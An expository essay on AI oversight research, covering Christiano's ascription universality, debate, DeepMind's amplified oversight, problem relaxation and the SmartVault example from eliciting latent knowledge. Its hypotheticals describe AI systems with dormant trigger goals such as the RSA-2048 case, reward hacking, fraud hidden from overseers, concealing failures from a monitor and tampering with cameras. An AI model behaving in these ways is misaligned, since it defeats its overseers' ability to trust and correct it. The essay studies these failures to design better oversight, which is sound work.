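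The reward premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the overseer's judgement rather than its knowledge. An overseer can know that the agent copied the essay and still reward the agent, because the overseer is lazy or doesn't understand why originality matters. Universality with respect to the agent helps only if the overseer's estimate of U is also as good as the observer's. Strictly, dominance guarantees this, because it applies to every quantity, including U. This makes universality a much stronger demand than knowing what the agent knows, because the observer also has to trust the overseer about what is valuable.

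The choice premise assumes that the agent keeps maximising reward in situations unlike those in training, which may well be false. A standard counterexample involves RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes and that nobody has factored. An agent might have learned to behave well until it sees the factors, and it would earn full reward throughout training. The overseer would know everything the agent currently knows, but the agent might not yet "know" that it will ever misbehave, so the overseer would have no such belief to match. Christiano treats this as a separate problem. He proposes searching during training for inputs, or descriptions of inputs, on which the agent would behave unacceptably. One such description is "The agent sees that someone has factored RSA-2048", and using it doesn't require factoring the number.

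Cost also limits how often an overseer can reward the agent. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the agent can judge at most a tenth of the agent's actions if oversight is to cost no more than the agent. Christiano accepts this limit as long as training needs few enough judgements.

The argument depends most on the premise of universality. Christiano explains that this premise is harder to satisfy than it would be if the observer trusted only reasoning it understood. The observer can have good reason to trust other reasoning too, so the overseer can't ignore it. His example is a computation that searches through simple programs for one that labels pictures correctly, and then runs that program on a new picture. Even if nobody understands the program, its record gives the observer good reason to believe it. If the program has in effect detected a certain curve in the new picture,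 the overseer has to know about the curve.

The overseer may trust a program because it works, but a record of success is limited evidence. Suppose a theorem-prover works by something like the intuition of the mathematician Ramanujan, and every statement that anyone has managed to check was true. This record fits the hypothesis that all the prover's statements are true, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are true only where someone can check them. If the overseer starts out thinking the first hypothesis nine times as likely as the second, the ratio will still be nine to one after a million checked theorems, which leaves a 10% chance that the prover is unreliable where no one can check it. When a reader worried that the probability might be close to 50%, Christiano asked where that figure came from. He added that a prover that is wrong outside the checkable cases is probably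 not catastrophic unless it is also working to make the system fail. The dangerous case is a prover that tells the truth in order to earn trust and exploit it later, and there the overseer has to know how the prover works internally.

Christiano is fairly hopeful about agents that design new ways of reasoning. If a process f designs a process g, people trust g because they trust f and f trusts g, and an overseer that has matched f's beliefs will know why f expects g to work. He worries more about computations that work but are opaque. In one of his examples, a computation predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. One number is the prediction, and the others implicitly represent beliefs about things nobody has named. The overseer can easily learn that the predictions are good, but it is hard to work out what the other numbers represent and whether to believe them.

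Even if all the premises hold, the argument shows only that the observer *expects* the chosen action to be better, not that it is better. The agent might make an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right. Christiano thinks an expectation is enough, because people worry about AI on the basis of arguments that something bad will happen, and a technique only needs to answer those arguments. Picking one agent out of a very large number raises the chance of getting a lucky one that can fool the overseer. In that case, he would require the overseer to dominate the whole process, including the picking.

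### Whose point of view, and which beliefs

Whether an overseer dominates a model depends on the observer. The overseer can dominate the model from Alice's point of view but not from Bob's, because Bob knows more and can see what the overseer has missed. Christiano accepts that this limits the conclusions to ones like "Google engineers believe that the AI they've built serves the user's interests reasonably well", and the user may disagree with the engineers.

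The definition also requires the overseer to know every particular fact that the observer knows, however irrelevant. The researcher Wei Dai asked what happens if X is a random number that the observer has just thought up. The overseer can't know it, so the equation fails, although the overseer may be excellent in every way that matters. He suggested a repair:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

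Under Wei Dai's condition, an observer who has heard the overseer's estimate of X would learn nothing more about X from any other information about the two sets of beliefs. The observer no longer has to adopt the estimate. Christiano replied with a case where this condition fails too. Two coins are lying on a table, and both the overseer and the model can see that the right-hand coin shows heads and the left-hand coin shows tails. Only the observer knows that the right-hand coin is the one that matters. X is 1 if the coin that matters shows heads and 0 otherwise, so the overseer estimates X at 0.5. On hearing this, the observer learns only that the coins differ and also stays at 0.5. But if the observer then hears that the overseer believes the right-hand coin shows heads, its estimate rises to 1. The condition therefore fails even though the model knows nothing about the coins that the overseer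 doesn't.

One might instead judge the overseer from the standpoint of somebody who knows less, and this may be unavoidable. Christiano expects that a human inside the overseer will have to see only a limited range of inputs, because arbitrary ones might lead to bad behaviour, and the limit also cuts off some of what the human knows. In the discussion below *Towards formalizing universality*, he defends the weaker standpoint by saying you should be fairly happy if you came to accept that, without knowing much chemistry, you would expect good outcomes from an AI. Such an AI could still cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. Christiano grants that nobody should end up having to prove statements of this kind, and sees the dependence on an observer as an artefact of his definition. Avoiding it would probably take an account of when a belief is justified, which philosophers have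 long worked on without getting far enough for this purpose.

"Reasonable" is the least formal part of the phrase "any reasonable procedure" and of the definition as a whole, as Christiano says. His guideline is that the procedure must not do the hard work. If a program answers "yes" to every question, it would be unreasonable to say it knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because all the knowledge would come from whoever credited the program with it.

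One commenter objected that an agent's beliefs can't be deduced from its outputs unless one already knows how the agent falls short of perfect rationality. A chess program that gives up its queen may have miscalculated, may have unusual beliefs about queens, or may be trying to lose. Christiano replies that he doesn't need to know which. The overseer has to dominate the beliefs under all the reasonable interpretations, and silly interpretations add no difficulty, because beliefs are hard to match only if actual work has made them accurate. For example, someone could say that an adding machine has opinions about what pleases God, but the overseer could easily match those opinions because nothing in the machine makes them accurate.

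The reply deals with interpretations that credit the model with too much, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the model has a particular piece of knowledge at all. Suppose a model answers questions about a room containing Alice and Bob by simulating every atom in it. Does the model know that Alice is unhappy? If it does, a universal overseer must be able to infer Alice's mood from the positions of atoms, which could take a lot of work. If it doesn't, the overseer can be universal without knowing anything about Alice. Christiano assumes for the moment that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to the model, and acknowledges that his definition is fuzzy here.

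Evan Hubinger raises a different difficulty in *Nuances with ascription universality*. If a system deceives its programmers, a table listing its output for every input would take the same deceptive actions without thinking about anything. An observer who looks only at the table's internal workings would find no hidden beliefs and might wrongly conclude that it is safe. Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to build such a table, but he does expect training to store the results of dangerous reasoning in a network that doesn't do that reasoning itself, as with the chess engine's table. This could happen when a powerful system trains a smaller one to imitate it.

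Christiano answered that the table is indeed easy to dominate, but that the overseer has to dominate the process that produced it. This saves the definition, though full transparency of the finished model would no longer be enough to establish universality, because the training process would have to be transparent too.

### Does the overseer have to understand everything?

If the overseer must know everything a model has learned, it may have to reverse-engineer the whole model. A reader who interpreted universality this way pointed out to Christiano that training would then amount to the overseer programming the model by hand, step by step. Such a method could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. The reader wondered whether the overseer might only need to understand enough to make sure the model is not doing something malign, which could be a lot easier.

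Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know what facts the model knows, whether or not those facts are malign. This is still narrower than fully understanding what the model does. He gave the example of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line formula to data. A program might fit house prices to floor area and age using ten thousand sales. The resulting formula probably doesn't know anything that the person who ran the program doesn't, yet running the program is far easier than choosing the formula's numbers by hand.

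The reply is convincing for linear regression, where anyone can look at the formula and the data, but it gives no reason to think the gap between knowing what a model knows and understanding the model is as wide for a large network. The reader's suggestion also keeps some appeal for the worst outcomes. If an unreliable theorem-prover is dangerous mainly when it is scheming, as Christiano allowed, an overseer that could reliably detect scheming would remove most of the danger without knowing every theorem.

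Looking for malign reasoning would not have solved the original problem of copied essays, because an agent that copies an essay need not be plotting anything. It did something that earned a reward, and the only thing wrong with the essay is that somebody else wrote it. An overseer who finds no malign reasoning will keep rewarding copies. To tell which reasoning is harmful, the overseer often has to know the same facts that the agent knows.

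### Perfect optimisation, then real training

Christiano divides the question of whether an overseer could be universal into two. The idealised question is whether the oversight procedure would be universal if all its optimisation were perfect. The practical question is whether interpretability and *weight sharing*, in which the overseer's assistants use the same network as the model they examine, can make up for imperfect optimisation.

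In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and each tries to win by exposing flaws in what the other says. In the idealised version, both debaters play perfectly, and the length of the debate depends only on how complex the model is. They don't need to look inside the model, because a perfect debater finds the decisive consideration however well hidden it is. If the agent copied its essay from a book, the opposing debater names the book. Assuming perfect optimisation, like assuming perfect transparency, gives the judge the missing fact without a search.

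Real debaters can't find one relevant detail in a vast amount of information through intelligence alone, so they need a hint about where to look. Christiano suggests training them together with the model and letting them share its weights and activations throughout. They could also refer to individual training examples. Another version gives a team of humans interpretability tools that show the model's reasoning and relate its behaviour to the training data.

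Christiano doesn't expect any practical version of debate to be universal unless the idealised version is, which is a good reason to study the idealised version first. But a debate that is universal under perfect play may be useless when real debaters can't find what perfect ones would. Even if idealised debate is universal, Christiano considers none of his practical versions plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. Perfect optimisation also has a drawback that perfect transparency lacks, because a perfect debater looks for whatever convinces the judge, and an invalid argument can be convincing.

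### Google DeepMind's version, and a compound that nobody understood

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make informed oversight part of Google DeepMind's safety plan. They state the standard informally: to rule out misalignment, it would be sufficient to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output, and always to endorse the output correctly. Correct endorsement corresponds to the premise of honest reward. An overseer who knew everything but approved of the wrong things would not meet this requirement.

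"Knew" has a very broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues call an output misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training process. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a simple detector that reads the AI's activations, to pick it out. Habits instilled by training also count, much as a person's unconscious biases do.

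Including the training process answers Hubinger's objection about the table, and one of the paper's scenarios shows why it matters. Developers train an AI to trade on the stock market, rewarding it for making money and penalising it if they catch it trading on inside information. These rewards favour an AI that commits fraud without getting caught. They may also favour one that "honestly believes" it did nothing wrong, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent trade. An overseer who read only the finished AI's beliefs about its own conduct could find no sign of fraud, but the training record would show that undetected fraud had earned rewards.

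Shah and colleagues don't claim that anyone can meet the standard in full. Their research on *amplified oversight* aims to meet it for one input and output at a time. The human's feedback should be as good as if they had understood all of the AI's reasons for that output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. This narrower goal addresses faulty rewards, but not the possibility that the AI will pursue some other goal in situations that training didn't cover, as in the RSA-2048 example. Shah and colleagues think informed oversight is tractable in principle but say they don't know whether it will work in practice.

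Suppose someone asks the AI to design a novel compound, and the compound turns out to be destructive in a way that nothing in the AI or its training had represented. Shah and colleagues compare the compound to "ice-nine", a fictional material in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. Informed oversight would not prevent this harm, because the reason for it lies in the environment, not in the AI. They class the harm as a mistake, along with the offence caused when an AI jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral.

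The compound also illustrates a risk that universality doesn't address. Before anyone makes it, the AI, the overseer and a well-informed observer might all put the probability of disaster at 0.001. Every condition in Christiano's argument can hold, and the observer can be right to endorse making the compound on the evidence available, but the disaster can still happen. Reading the AI's reasoning more closely would not have helped, because it contained no warning.

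To guard against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and having a separate system check each action before it is carried out. A separate system that relies on the same chemical knowledge would have the same gaps, but making a milligram of the compound in a sealed chamber could reveal something missing from that knowledge. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. However, they name the development of harmful technologies as one of the two settings where such harm is most plausible.

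The two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. An AI that designs a compound must represent a good deal about its structure, and the destructive property may follow from that structure by a long calculation that the AI never performed. Whether the AI could "in principle" have predicted the property then depends on how much calculation one allows. If a probe could have read the danger from the AI's activations, the harm would be a case of misalignment, and an overseer who approved the compound would have failed to learn something the AI knew.

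## Telling conceptual problems from engineering problems

An overseer can approve a dangerous compound because it has no tool for reading the danger from the model's activations. It can also approve one after reading all the information the model has about it, because nobody has worked out how much risk to accept. A better tool would help only in the first case.

An idealised assumption can help distinguish conceptual problems from engineering problems. A problem is *conceptual* relative to an assumption if it remains when we grant the assumption, and an *engineering* problem if it disappears. Engineering problems in this sense can be very hard. Factoring RSA-2048 is an engineering problem relative to unlimited computing power, since a computer could try every possible divisor, but nobody has factored it.

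*Problem relaxation as a tactic* contains a good example of the test. It considers how to penalise an AI for its side effects, such as a broken vase, and imagines a function that magically lists all of them. The function removes the problem of detecting side effects, but somebody still has to decide which ones are the AI's fault. An AI penalised for every broken vase will try to stop people from breaking vases too. If it is penalised only for those that count as its own fault, it may blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that don't count.

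### The verdict depends on what one grants

The coding agent's overseer has at least five problems. It has to locate the agent's goal in the weights, translate any of the agent's concepts that people lack, and finish reading before the patch goes live. It also has to decide which plans count as harmful and, if it penalises those plans, keep the agent from learning to conceal them. Each column in the table includes the assumptions in the columns to its left.

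| Problem | Access to the numbers | A legible, faithful and complete account | Time to read it | Readability that survives training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a goal in the weights | Remains | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Translating unfamiliar concepts | Remains | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Reading fast enough | Remains | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Concealment under training pressure | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |
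| Deciding which plans count as harmful | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Four of the five problems are conceptual under some of the table's assumptions and engineering problems under others, so calling one of them "conceptual" means little without naming the assumption. Concealment, for example, is a conceptual problem if we assume a complete account of a finished model, but an engineering problem if we assume a tool that stays accurate throughout training.

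A complete account of how an agent produced one patch covers only the goals that played a part in producing it. It may leave out what the agent would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, so finding a dormant goal requires a complete account of the whole model.

Assuming that the overseer has a complete, legible account of the model removes the translation problem by definition, since a legible account is one the overseer understands. If the model relies on a concept that people cannot grasp at all, no account of the model can be both legible and complete, so the assumption cannot be met. A more cautious assumption is that the overseer has the best explanation a human could understand. Translation would then remain a problem wherever that explanation is poor.

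In every column, someone still has to decide which plans count as harmful, and write access would not change that. Suppose the agent reasons that the monitor records ten thousand harmless timeouts a day, and that engineers would notice serious errors sooner if it stopped recording timeouts. The agent also expects about one timeout a week to be a lost payment. The overseer can read all of this at leisure and still wonder whether the agent is hiding failures or tidying up sensibly. The overseer learns about the lost payments by reading, but still has to decide how many are too many.

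### What a solution proves, and what a failure proves

An assumption that makes a problem easier than the real one is a *relaxation*. Perfect transparency and unlimited computing power are both relaxations. A *worst-case assumption* makes the problem harder than the real one may be, for example by supposing that the overseer has no interpretability tools at all. Let R be the set of methods that solve the relaxed problem, P the set that solve the real one, and W the set that solve the worst case. Then

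W ⊆ P ⊆ R

Any method that works in the worst case works in reality, and any method that works in reality works under the relaxation. So if nothing solves the relaxed problem, nothing solves the real one. Solving the relaxed problem proves much less, because the solution may depend on the relaxation. Finding a worst case that nobody could solve also proves much less, because that case may never arise.

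For example, suppose the overseer rejects every patch whose reasoning mentions keeping errors from the monitor. This works if the overseer can read the agent perfectly, but that is little evidence that it would work with a real tool for reading the agent. Now suppose the overseer can't read the agent at all, and instead runs each patch for a month on a copy of the payment service that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. If this test catches enough faults, it will still catch them when the overseer also has a tool for reading the agent.

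Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, uses relaxation to find the hard parts of alignment. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't plan the route around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but would plan an electric car's route around charging stations, which are scarcer. Computing power and data are growing so fast that he treats them as plentiful too, so the hard parts of alignment are those that would still be hard with unlimited amounts of both. This argument does not carry over to transparency, because good interpretability is not plentiful. Assuming transparency has to be justified by the fact that it isolates the conceptual problems, whether or not good tools are on the way.

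In a comment on his own post, Wentworth adds that a relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, so if it looks harder, somebody has made a mistake. One such mistake is to treat a permission as a requirement. Another commenter, John Maxwell, had wondered whether the "malign universal prior" problem would affect any algorithm given enough data and computing power, or only Solomonoff induction, where researchers expect it. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data. Wentworth answered that a researcher with unlimited computing power is allowed to use Solomonoff induction but doesn't have to. If avoiding it solves the problem, the problem is easy. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only if nobody knows a solution even with everything allowed.

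Cryptographers use the opposite kind of assumption. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that the inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. Usually nobody is reading, but a method that defeats this eavesdropper also works in any less pessimistic situation. If no method does, people know they must stop the eavesdropping some other way. Some alignment researchers make a similar assumption when they work on *relaxed adversarial training*, the search for descriptions of inputs on which a model would misbehave. They expect to have some interpretability tools but assume they have none, because they want a method that doesn't rely on them.

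Researchers find it useful to assume perfect transparency tools for one purpose and no tools for another, partly because both assumptions are simple. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* calls the worst case the second-simplest assumption about the facts, after the assumption that the problem never comes up. It is much harder to reason about a tool that can read only part of a model, and only some of the time.

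A solution to the relaxed problem can also help somebody solve the real one. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* describes an example from work on side effects, where it helped to assume a complete mathematical description of what people want. Assuming unlimited computing power or a perfect model of the world had not helped. With such a description, the harm an AI does can be defined as the amount by which it reduces people's ability to get what they want. This gave "impact" a definite meaning, which it had lacked, but it couldn't be used in a real system because nobody has the description. The next step was therefore to penalise the AI for changing how attainable goals are in general, whichever goals people turn out to have. The resulting method has loopholes, as the post acknowledges, but it still seemed worth pursuing a year later.

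### When the inference breaks

The relation between W, P and R holds only if the relaxation purely adds options and the worst-case assumption purely removes them, but many analyses add some options and remove others.

Christiano and colleagues study honest reporting in a model that reasons with a Bayes net. The Bayes net is a simplification, but it is also a worst-case assumption. Such a model could turn up, so they require a training method to work on it, however unlikely it is. A method that fails this test may still work on every model that anyone actually trains. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that every training strategy ARC had considered fails in some describable case, and adds that such cases may or may not come up in practice. A method that passes the test has still not passed the worst case, which includes messier models. Christiano and colleagues would go on to those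 if a method solved the simple cases.

An idealised model can also leave out something that real methods could use. In the case of the trading AI that honestly believes it committed no fraud, an analyst might assume that an overseer can read the finished AI's beliefs perfectly but has no other information. This overseer lacks the training record, which a real developer has, so a conclusion that nobody could find the fraud doesn't apply to real developers. The analyst can fix the argument by assuming that the overseer has the training record too.

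Granting unlimited computing power to both the overseer and the agent has a similar defect. The overseer can examine every plan the agent might carry out, but the agent can search just as thoroughly for a plan that will fool the overseer. The assumption may or may not make the overseer's problem easier, depending on the setup.

### A chess program for an impossible computer

MIRI's researchers usually relax the limit on computing power, a method they call *unbounded analysis*. Their favourite illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued correctly that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation, such as those Charles Babbage wanted his engine to perform, because each step follows necessarily from the previous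 one. In chess, he thought, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can reply in many ways. His conclusion was wrong, but he had noticed that chess is hard to compute because a game can continue in an enormous number of ways.

In 1950 Claude Shannon published a method by which a machine could play perfect chess. The machine doesn't need to know which move will come next, because it can consider all of them. It gives every finished game a value of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then works backwards. If V(s) is the value of a position s, and s′ stands for any position one move later, then

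V(s) = the highest V(s′), if the machine is to move

V(s) = the lowest V(s′), if the opponent is to move

The machine always moves to a position with the highest value. The search ends because, as *Unbounded analysis* explains, a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. No real computer could finish it, though, because with thirty legal moves in each position and forty moves by each player, there are about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, possible games.

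Shannon then described imperfect methods that look only a few moves ahead and count the pieces. In 1997, 47 years after his paper, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That took several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which lets the machine stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered.

If we assume unlimited computing power, everything between Shannon's search and Deep Blue was engineering. Poe's difficulty was conceptual, since more gears would not have helped him. *Unbounded analysis* suggests that Shannon had an easier time mainly because Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had by then worked out what computation is. Poe thought he could prove that no machine could play chess, but he just hadn't thought of the search. People who use the method could make the same mistake. If nobody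 can solve a relaxed problem today, it may be unsolvable, or researchers may be missing an idea, as Poe was.

MIRI wants to find the parts of alignment where researchers are still in Poe's position. One of its test problems is to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The problem would be easy, in principle, if an indestructible box displayed a score for the amount of diamond. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and give more weight to simpler ones. It would then choose the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will lead to high scores, without having to examine how any of them works. If the box can be damaged, however, the best way to get a high score is probably to open it and change the number.

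To pursue diamond itself, the program has to find the carbon atoms in its world model that are bonded to four others. In 2015 MIRI could not say how to write that part of the program, even for the Jupiter-sized computer. Making a world model readable is therefore still a conceptual problem when computing power is unlimited, although assuming perfect transparency removes it. If one assumes only that a complete account is available, there is still the problem of reading it fast enough, which a large enough computer could solve. Because the two assumptions expose different problems, an analyst who has used one can still learn something from the other.

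In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that unlimited computing power might make the diamond problem harder, because the system would try to predict a future that branches without limit. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, replied that one can always leave computing power unused. Another reader agreed that the extra power can't make the problem harder but thought it might direct researchers to the wrong part of it. A system with unlimited power can describe everything in a single particle-level model, so researchers worry about what happens to its goal when carbon atoms no longer appear in that model. A limited system would switch between coarse and fine models and would need to keep "carbon atom" linked correctly across them. This reader expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem.

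Soares is right about the logic. The reader makes a fair point about where people look for solutions, which the logic doesn't settle. But when the limited system changes models, its goal must still refer to the right things, so the reader has mostly restated the problem.

### Checks for empty solutions

Nobody can run a program that needs an impossibly large computer, so mistakes that would show up at once in ordinary software can go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* describes some ways a solution can look complete but achieve nothing.

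The basic check is whether one can write the program. For example, a philosopher might say that an ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, using random numbers as placeholders for the goodness of each move. The programmer discovers that nobody has said how to compute goodness only when everything else is finished. Trying to write that function on a whiteboard would have revealed the gap much sooner.

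The check works for an overseer with perfect transparency too. Its program might be:

```
account = read(agent, patch)
if contains_harmful_plan(account):
    reject(patch)
```

Under the transparency assumption, a developer has `read` but still has to work out how to write `contains_harmful_plan`. The developer could implement that function by asking a person, which is at least a definite procedure, but the solution is then only as good as the person's judgement.

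A program can also be easy to write because the researcher has assumed away the confusing part. MIRI's example is the *tiling agents* problem, in which an agent wants to build a successor, perhaps an improved version of itself, that keeps the same goals. If the agent could simulate the successor exactly, it could approve the successor whenever the results were good. But an agent has to be larger than any successor it simulates, so every generation would be smaller than the last. The aim was to understand how an agent could approve a successor at least as capable as itself.

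*Unbounded analysis* recommends turning such a complaint into a new requirement. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The agent might do this by searching for a mathematical proof that its successor will act well. To trust a successor that acts only on what it can prove safe, the agent must believe that what the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent would have to prove that its own system is sound. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out for any consistent system of the usual kind. The new version is still very unrealistic, but it contains a problem that nobody knew how to solve.

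An idealisation may keep the wrong features of real reasoning. In 2016, twelve anonymous reviewers assessed three MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One reviewer expected real agents to rely mostly on heuristics, using logic only when it helps, and doubted that difficulties about proofs would affect them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. But he also agreed with another reviewer that reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into similar problems, and noted that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. This weakens his reply, because it suggests that practical reasoners have something the logical agent lacks. *Unbounded analysis* treats that possibility as a challenge to the critic to show how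 probabilities solve the problem. This is a reasonable way to make progress, but the critic can be right without being able to show how.

An undefined term can also hide the confusing part of a problem. A known short program would seek reward very intelligently on an unlimited computer, as long as an impenetrable barrier separated it from the world except for its senses and actions. Without the barrier, the agent could drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody knows how to make the program take this into account. A researcher could add a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" and present the result as a solution. But if nobody can say how to calculate the term, there is still no program. *Unbounded analysis* suggests being suspicious of any paper that was very easy to write.

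Passing these checks does not make a method work in practice. In an email that Soares quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, describes the usual order of progress using the example of an AI with an off switch. At first people joke that holding the switch could be dangerous. Then they recognise the open problem of making the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Later they solve this problem assuming unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with the machine learning of the day. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counts it as progress because people who knew of it would no longer overlook the problem. He expects only the simple core of a solution to carry over to real systems.

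### Propose an algorithm, then tell how it fails

Christiano works from worst cases. He is looking for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. The method must also be competitive, meaning that it produces an AI nearly as useful as one trained without it. Christiano proposes an algorithm, looks for a story of how it could fail, and then repairs the algorithm or tries another. One plausible story is enough to reject an algorithm, and thinking of one is often quicker than finding out how the algorithm would behave in practice.

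For example, one could train an AI to predict what a set of cameras will show, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and carry out the plans that get the best ratings. In Christiano's story, the AI understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows a pleasant fiction. One could then give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. But finding a good model of the world may have taken far more work than the assistants can do or check piece by piece, so the model may contain information that the assistants can't uncover.

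Another proposal is to search only for models that people can understand and that still predict the videos. In the story of how this could fail, the model describes the world as atoms and reads the video data straight from the atoms of the simulated computer. Facts about people and cameras would make this model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. He then noticed that the model didn't need to use atoms. Its concepts only had to be simpler than human ones or just very different, and he thought this version of the story could really happen.

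Christiano and colleagues present the method as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what the trained system should do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad system that training could produce instead. Theorists who study ordinary algorithms play a similar game, in which the breaker might offer a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can specify the graph completely, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world, so its plausibility is partly a matter of judgement. Adding detail can expose an implausible story.

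Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this process at 25–50%. If no strategy survived, he hoped to end up with a simple situation in which misalignment seemed inevitable, which would at least show what makes the problem hard. He didn't expect a proof of safety in either case, and he thought a method that looked good on paper would still need far more practical than theoretical work. He also saw a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insights would come, in which case only the practical work would matter.

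Many people object that the models in these stories are unrealistically simple. Real networks don't simulate physics from the bottom up or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but he expects powerful models to include steps that resemble deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics at some level. If a technique fails on a model that does only these things, he doubts it will work on one that does much else as well. He knows of no alignment technique that works *because* a model is complicated. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. He thinks a technique is more likely to work on simple models and fail on complex ones than the reverse, and in that case he would start with the simple models and then move on to the complex ones.

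This answers the charge of simplicity well, but a story can involve a realistic model and still be unlikely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two situations that alignment researchers often confuse. In the first, a misaligned AI is choosing its actions and will look for one that gets past its overseer. If only ten of a thousand possible edits would escape notice, a capable agent that wants to hide a failure will choose one of the ten. In the second, a training process is producing an agent, and the process isn't designed to produce a treacherous one. If ten of a thousand equally likely agents would pass every test and then hide failures, training produces one of them 1% of the time.

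Assuming the worst about the agent's edits is a realistic prediction, but assuming the worst about which agent will come out of training is a choice about what to prepare for. Christiano openly makes this choice because he wants a method that works no matter what neural networks learn. A developer choosing between two imperfect methods needs to know how often each one fails, and can't learn that from a story of how it could fail.

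## What full access to a model's reasoning leaves unsolved

Christiano, Cotra and Xu tell the longest series of such failure stories in their report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is what a model knows but does not show in its output. Partway through, they suppose that people can examine all of the model's reasoning, neatly laid out as a Bayes net, and the people still can't tell what the model knows.

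### The guarded vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI does it. The main part of this AI is a *predictor*. It takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. As in Christiano's earlier camera story, the AI then picks the actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

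Many action sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow. If one lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one, the video will look just as good as if the thief had been stopped. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a more capable AI may find a way around any set of sensors, and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's own security system.

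The predictor must have taken the picture in front of the camera into account, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the theft. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner can ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft works. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

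Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep the questions simple. They count a wrong answer against a training method only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly false, and the model knows it is false. This excludes borderline cases and means nobody has to decide what the AI is "trying" to do.

### Every node, but no labels

In their test case, the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. The owner's net has a variable, or *node*, for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such node and instead have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there. Someone who knows this can easily work out an honest answer by finding the points that contain diamond and checking whether they are on the pedestal.

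Suppose the overseer has a printout of every node, value and arrow in the predictor's net, but no labels. The diamond is on the pedestal whenever nodes 38 and 187 have the same value. The overseer can see that both have the value 6, but thousands of other pairs match too. It could collect cases in which it knows where the diamond is and look for something in the net that tracks the diamond's location in all of them. Comparing nodes 38 and 187 passes this test, but so does reading node 912, which represents whether the camera will show a diamond. The two methods give different answers only when somebody has tampered with the camera, and if the tampering is good enough, the overseer can't identify those cases.

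The arrows help the overseer somewhat. The overseer knows which node is the video, because the video is the output, and can see that node 912 is close to that node. But a large net may contain many nodes between the diamond and the video, and "the diamond is there" may correspond to a complicated function of millions of them.

A legible account would solve this problem by definition, so the difficulty is producing one from a complete printout. Christiano and colleagues compare the overseer to people who receive the code of the simulation they live in, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns it into video. Those people might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code by ordinary science, but once they have it, they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday objects. The right answer might be obvious once they found it.

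The researchers don't rule out that people could find the labels, but they object that "people would recognise the right answer" is not a procedure. They want to describe how people would recognise it for any net, because they need that description to train a reporter.

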